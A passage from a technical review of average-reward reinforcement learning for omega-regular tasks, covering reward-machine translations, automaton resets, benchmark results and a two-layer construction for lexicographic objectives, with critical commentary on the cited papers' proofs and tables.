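The extension therefore covers only fairness specifications, which are unaffected by adding or removing a finite history. GF a and FG a qualify, but F a does not. The article's proof does not account for automaton states that the agent can enter only by reading labels from the ramp. After a reset, the agent can never return to these states either, so the product isn't always weakly communicating in the strict sense. For a fairness task, this shouldn't matter to a learner that keeps trying resets, because it leaves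 such states and the automaton can still accept from its initial state.

Wan and Sutton cite a result that weakly communicating MDPs are the most general class in which an algorithm can be guaranteed to find an optimal policy from a single stream of experience.

### A translation for every omega-regular task

Le and colleagues cover every omega-regular task by allowing products with parts that the agent cannot move between. Their reward machine records each transition of the product that the agent has observed. It uses this record to identify regions where the agent could stay forever and satisfy the task by taking one fixed action in each state. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in such a region and takes those actions. If the agent deviates, the rewards stop until the agent discovers a new transition.

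This construction has no penalty to tune. A policy's average reward is at most its probability of satisfying the task, and the best average reward equals the best probability. If a policy's average reward is within 0.01 of the best, its probability of satisfying the task is therefore also within 0.01 of the best. The proof of Kazemi and colleagues' lemma implies a weaker bound, which they do not state. If the best average is v and c is below c\*, a positional policy that falls short of v by ε satisfies the task with probability at least 1 − ε/v. In the example where b occurs every 20 steps, v is 0.05, so a policy that falls short by 0.01 is only guaranteed to satisfy the task with probability at least 0.8.

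The drawback is the number of possible records. With two places, two actions and a two-state automaton, the product has 32 conceivable transitions and so about 4.3 billion possible records, although any one run passes through at most 33 records.

To learn in such products, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the tolerated error is 1/k, and the allowed chance of failure is 1/k². The failure chances sum to less than 1.65, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy is optimal. The algorithm needs a simulator, and the 2026 article classifies the approach as episodic. A more direct approach may be possible, since Yu and colleagues mention that Yu and Heidt have developed model-free average-reward algorithms for general products of this kind.

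Le and colleagues answered yes to two open questions from *A framework for transforming specifications in reinforcement learning* (2022), by Alur, Bansal and colleagues. Alur, Bansal and colleagues had shown that no translation from LTL to discounted reward preserves optimality in every environment, and asked whether a translation to average reward could. They also asked whether any algorithm can learn LTL tasks in the limit.

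Alur, Bansal and colleagues' definition of a translation forbids any dependence on the transition probabilities. Kazemi and colleagues' construction does not meet this definition, because a safe c depends on how rare the gust is. They give a family of reward machines, one for each c, and prove that in each environment every machine with a low enough c works. Alur, Bansal and colleagues had also ruled out a general translation whose reward machine takes only the labels as input. Kazemi and colleagues' machine takes only labels and resets as input, and it can work because they restrict the tasks and the policies and let c depend on the environment.

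### What no learner can promise

All these guarantees concern what happens in the limit, as learning continues forever. Le and colleagues note that neither LTL tasks nor average reward can be learned to a set accuracy and confidence within a time bounded in advance. The reason is again that, for any fixed number of trials, a decisive event can be too rare for those trials to reveal, even in a communicating environment. For example, a robot that must keep visiting a room may face two doors, one that never opens and one that almost never does. If it settles on the door that never opens, it satisfies its task with probability 0.

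Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, conclude that convergence in the limit is close to the strongest possible guarantee. Stronger guarantees exist for restricted classes, including one by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024), but they rely on a quantity the learner cannot observe, such as the smallest transition probability. Other work measures regret, the reward or success that an agent loses while learning. Chang and Bansal cite a regret-free algorithm for LTL tasks by Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), which first identifies the structure of the environment from data with a certain confidence.

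Chang and Bansal also object to the unknown thresholds in earlier model-free translations, and the same objection applies to c. Their algorithm directly learns the probability of reaching a target, with one number per state-action pair and no threshold. It converges if the agent cannot circulate forever without the run ending. But each new run starts from the initial state, so the algorithm depends on the environment resets that Kazemi and colleagues set out to avoid.

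## How well does it learn, with one objective and with two?

### Ten small benchmarks

Kazemi and colleagues tested the translation on ten simulated environments with between 4 and 2,592 states. All are communicating and have absolute liveness tasks. According to their page of case studies, several are variants of textbook exercises. In frozenSmall and frozenLarge the agent crosses slippery ice, and in windy and windyStoch a wind pushes it off course. In grid5x5 it must keep visiting a start square and a goal square and, from some point on, avoid traps. In doublegrid one controller moves two agents. In the two busyRing benchmarks the agent must complete the strategy of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared resource next. The adverse benchmark consists of two long connected chains of states, one of which misleads an agent trying to satisfy the task.

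The experiments used Mungojerrie, a tool for testing reward schemes of this kind. According to its manual, the University of Colorado Boulder's *Mungojerrie*, a model checker takes the policy from the table once learning ends and computes its probability of satisfying the task. The score therefore isn't affected by luck in a short test run or by the agent's exploratory actions. The model checker needs the transition probabilities, which the experimenters have but the agent does not.

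### Learning in a single lifetime

One experiment compared the new method with two earlier ones, by Hahn and colleagues and by Bozkurt and colleagues, without resetting the environment. Both earlier methods used ordinary discounted Q-learning. Each method has several settings, such as step sizes, exploration rate, discount factors and reset penalty. Kazemi and colleagues did not tune these settings, because a working combination might not exist for the earlier methods. Instead, they drew 200 random combinations for each method on each benchmark and trained with each for 10 million steps, for 6,000 runs in total.

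On many of the benchmarks, every policy the earlier methods learned satisfied the task with probability 0. On every benchmark, the new method had at least one combination that produced a policy satisfying the task with probability 1.

That claim covers only the best of 200 attempts. It would hold even if the other 199 had failed, and the published plot shows that results varied widely. An agent with only one lifetime gets one attempt, so the share of successful settings matters more to a user than the maximum. The paper does not give that share as a number.

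The random draws also favoured some settings over others. Kazemi and colleagues describe the distributions as log-uniform, so equal ratios are equally likely. For the size of the reset penalty, between 1 and 200, half the draws then fall below about 14, and only about one in twenty reaches 150. For the discount factor γ, between 0.99 and 0.99999, only about two draws in 200 exceed 0.9999. For ζ and γ_B, the other parameters of the earlier methods, half the draws fall below 0.71 and one or two in 200 exceed 0.99. The default values in Mungojerrie are 0.99 for ζ and γ_B and 0.99999 for γ, so the earlier methods rarely ran near their usual settings. However, Kazemi and colleagues chose the end points of the ranges by finding values that worked with environment resets. On tasks where the automaton can make a wrong guess that it cannot undo, better settings would probably not have made the earlier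 methods work.

A bigger problem is that the new method differs from the old ones in two ways, and either could explain the result. It maximises average reward instead of discounted reward, and it can reset the automaton. The irrevocable guesses are a defect of the product, and automaton resets repair it whatever the agent maximises. Discounted Q-learning on the same reward machine, resets included, might have done just as well with a discount factor close enough to 1. Without that comparison, the results mainly support automaton resets, although *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* concludes that they support the hypothesis that average reward suits continuing tasks better than discounting. The comparison looks easy to run, since the University of Colorado Boulder manual lists the learning algorithm and the reward scheme as separate options.

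### Training time when the other methods get resets

In another experiment, Kazemi and colleagues gave the earlier methods the environment resets they were designed for, while the new method still learned in one lifetime. They tuned every method by hand for the shortest training time and used the model checker to confirm that the resulting policies were optimal. The times below are in seconds, averaged over five runs.

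| Benchmark | Product states | Training steps, new method | New method | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 507 | 10 million | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 500,000 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 3 million | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 366 | 1 million | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2 million | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
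| grid5x5 | 100 | 200,000 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| ishift | 29 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 12 million | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC2 | 288 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 1.5 million | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was fastest on three benchmarks, tied on one, in between on three and slowest on three. Kazemi and colleagues call it competitive, which is fair, especially since it had to recover from its own mistakes while the others periodically returned to a good starting state. The total times are also close, at 41, 45 and 43 seconds, but largely because of one benchmark, frozenSmall. Without it, the totals are 40, 25 and 33 seconds.

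The new method was slowest on both of the largest products, by a factor of about five on doublegrid and between 1.5 and 2.6 on busyRingMC4. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and difficulty doesn't depend only on size: adverse has a tenth as many states as doublegrid but needed almost as many steps. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the method compares better with the others on larger problems.

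Computing time is also an odd measure for an agent that learns in the physical world. The number of steps matters more there, and the table lists it only for the new method. A robot that takes one step per second would need 139 days for the 12 million steps of doublegrid, and more than two days even for grid5x5. A fair comparison would also count the earlier methods' environment resets, each of which might require a person to carry the robot back.

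The reset penalties are more encouraging, because penalties much smaller than the lemma requires often worked. Setting c = −1 was enough on eight of the ten benchmarks, doublegrid used −2, and only adverse used a large penalty, −150. The lemma never covers c = −1, because its threshold, −1/p_min, is always below −1. The large penalty for adverse would also fit the theory if the misleading chain allows many accepting transitions before it fails.

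However, Kazemi and colleagues could find out that −1 was enough, or that −150 was needed, because they could check the finished policies against the full model. Someone facing an unknown environment can't tune these values, or the exploration rate, that way. On windy, the tuned agent chose a random action in 95 percent of its steps. This is harmless when only the final table matters, but for most of its training such an agent would hardly perform its task.

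The 2026 article reprints this table unchanged, along with the single-lifetime experiment. Its new experiments concern agents with a second objective.

### Adding an ordinary reward

A patrol robot should keep returning to its charger, but its owner may also want it to cover as much ground as possible. The logical task, returning to the charger, comes first. Among the policies most likely to satisfy it, the agent should find one with the highest average of an ordinary reward, such as one for ground covered. This ordering is called lexicographic, meaning that no gain in the second objective can compensate for a loss in the first.

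*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* illustrates the difficulty with an example in which the task is GF a, and a holds at place A but not at place B. The agent earns 1 for each step it stays at B and 0 otherwise. Always staying at B earns the best possible average but fails the task, while always staying at A satisfies the task but earns nothing.

The agent can compromise by staying at B for k steps, going to A, coming back and starting again. Each round takes k + 2 steps, so the average is k/(k + 2), which is 0.99 for k = 198. Any fixed k satisfies GF a, and a larger k always gives a higher average. The average reaches 1 only if k keeps growing from round to round, which requires unlimited memory. The designer wants these ever rarer visits, unlike the ever rarer resets that were a loophole for FG a, because GF a doesn't set how often the agent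 must visit A.

Giving the agent a bonus of w for each accepting transition, on top of the ordinary reward, does not produce the compromise. The agent takes an accepting transition on every step that starts at A, so staying at A is worth w per step, staying at B is worth 1, and the rounds are worth (k + w)/(k + 2), which is always less than the larger of 1 and w. The agent therefore ignores the task when w is below 1 and the ordinary reward when w is above 1.

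### A reward machine with two layers

The 2026 article solves this by interrupting the agent at random. The reward machine consists of two copies of the automaton, which the article calls layers. In the first layer, the agent collects the ordinary reward, and on each ordinary step the machine moves the agent to the second layer with a small probability β. In the second layer, the machine adds a negative amount c₁ to the ordinary reward on every step, large enough that the best step in this layer gives less reward than the worst step in the first. The agent returns to the first layer by taking an accepting transition.

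The agent can also return to the first layer through a reset action. A second reset action returns the automaton to its initial state, and each reset incurs a large penalty c₂. As in the translation for a single objective, the resets keep the product communicating, so Differential Q-learning can work on it without changes.

With β = 0.05, an agent in the example stays at B for 20 steps on average before an interruption. It then takes two steps to go to A and back, and returns to the first layer. It earns 20 rewards in 22 steps, or about 0.91 per step, without having to count anything. In general, this policy earns 1/(1 + 2β) per step, which approaches 1 as β shrinks.

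The article proves that this works for every absolute liveness task in a communicating environment. For any positive tolerance, if β is small enough and c₂ is low enough for that β, every positional policy that maximises average reward in the extended product satisfies the task with the highest possible probability. Its ordinary average reward also falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most the tolerance. Such a policy needs only finite memory in the environment. If no policy can satisfy the task, the agent maximises the ordinary reward.

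The designer has to choose β before c₂, because the agent can escape every interruption by accepting a penalty, and the penalty needed to deter this depends on β. Suppose the agent could earn 1 per step by neglecting the task and at most 0.5 by doing it. Neglect incurs penalties of about β times |c₂| per step, so it stops being worthwhile only when |c₂| exceeds roughly 0.5/β, which is 50 for β = 0.01 and 500 for β = 0.001. Getting closer to the optimum therefore tends to require a larger penalty. It also gives the agent less practice, because interruptions become rarer.

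A further theorem removes the remaining gap. After training with a fixed β, the designer keeps the learned policy but gradually reduces the probability of an interruption towards 0. The time lost to interruptions then becomes negligible and the policy reaches the exact optimum, but this requires unlimited memory.

The published theorem requires only that the probabilities tend to 0, which is not enough. If the probability at step i is 1/(i + 1)², an agent starting at B has a one-half chance of never being interrupted, and with probability 1 it is interrupted only finitely many times. After the last interruption it stays at B forever and fails GF a. The theorem also needs the probabilities to add up to infinity. With the sequence 1/(i + 1), which meets this condition, the interruptions never stop, and about 13 occur in the first million steps.

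### Seven case studies with two objectives

The 2026 article tests the two-layer machine on seven case studies with between 2 and 28 environment states and up to 896 product states. Training took less than two seconds per case study and by default used a single run of a million steps. The reset penalties, again tuned by hand, were between 50 and 100 in size. In all seven case studies, the learned policy satisfied the task with probability 1.

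The article describes the ordinary rewards as almost optimal. On the two-state example, infmem, the average was 0.999 against an optimum of 1. For the other six examples, the article states an optimum of 0, and the results were −0.100 on vessels and between −0.001 and 0.004 on five grids. Whether −0.100 is close to optimal depends on the range of the rewards, which the article does not give, though the files are available for download. The table also includes no other method for comparison.

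The average of 0.999 for infmem is hard to reconcile with the table's caption, which gives β = 0.05 as the default and lists no other value for infmem. A policy with that β would earn about 0.91, and less if the average included exploration. Earning 0.999 would require a β of about 0.0005, or one that shrinks over time as in the second theorem. The name infmem, presumably short for "infinite memory", suggests that the authors evaluated the policy with a shrinking β, but they do not say so. The averages of 0.004 and 0.002 on two of the grids are also above the stated optimum of 0. An average over a finite run can exceed the optimum through a lucky start or random rewards, although a long-run average can't. The May 2025 preprint of *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* has the same figures as the published version, and neither explains them.

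This makes the table weak evidence for how close the method gets to the best ordinary reward. It doesn't cast doubt on the satisfaction probabilities, assuming they come from the model checker as in the other experiments.

Trivedi and co-authors write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to consider lexicographic omega-regular objectives with average rewards in reinforcement learning. The claim should be narrower, because Křetínský (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, had already studied an agent that must satisfy an omega-regular task while it maximises an average reward, with both the probabilities and the rewards unknown. If every state can be reached from every other, a finite-memory strategy can satisfy the task with probability 1 and, with any chosen confidence below certainty, come within any chosen distance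 of the best average. However, Křetínský assumes that the agent knows in advance which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities. The two-layer machine needs neither, but its guarantee holds only in the limit and for suitable values of β and c₂.

### From tables to neural networks

In all these experiments the agent learns a table of values, which is manageable with 15,426 product states but grows quickly as agents are added. Doublegrid has 1,296 environment states, the number that two agents on 36 squares would give. A third agent would raise this to 46,656 and a fourth to about 1.7 million, and the automaton would multiply these numbers further.

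Larger problems call for function approximation, which replaces the table of values with a neural network or similar model that estimates them. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* leaves this to future work, with the hope that average reward will become as successful in continuing tasks as discounting has been in episodic ones. This omission is important because the paper argues against discounting partly on the grounds that it does not fit function approximation. Wan and colleagues trained neural networks on continuing tasks, but with ordinary rewards and no automaton.

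The convergence guarantees for tables of values do not apply to neural networks. A network would also have to represent the effect of rare penalties such as −150 alongside rewards of 0 and 1, and an error in one state can spread to others that the network represents similarly. Checking the result would also be harder. The experimenters could tune c and confirm that their policies were optimal because Mungojerrie stores the whole environment as an explicit graph. An environment too large for a table of values would usually be too large for such a graph.
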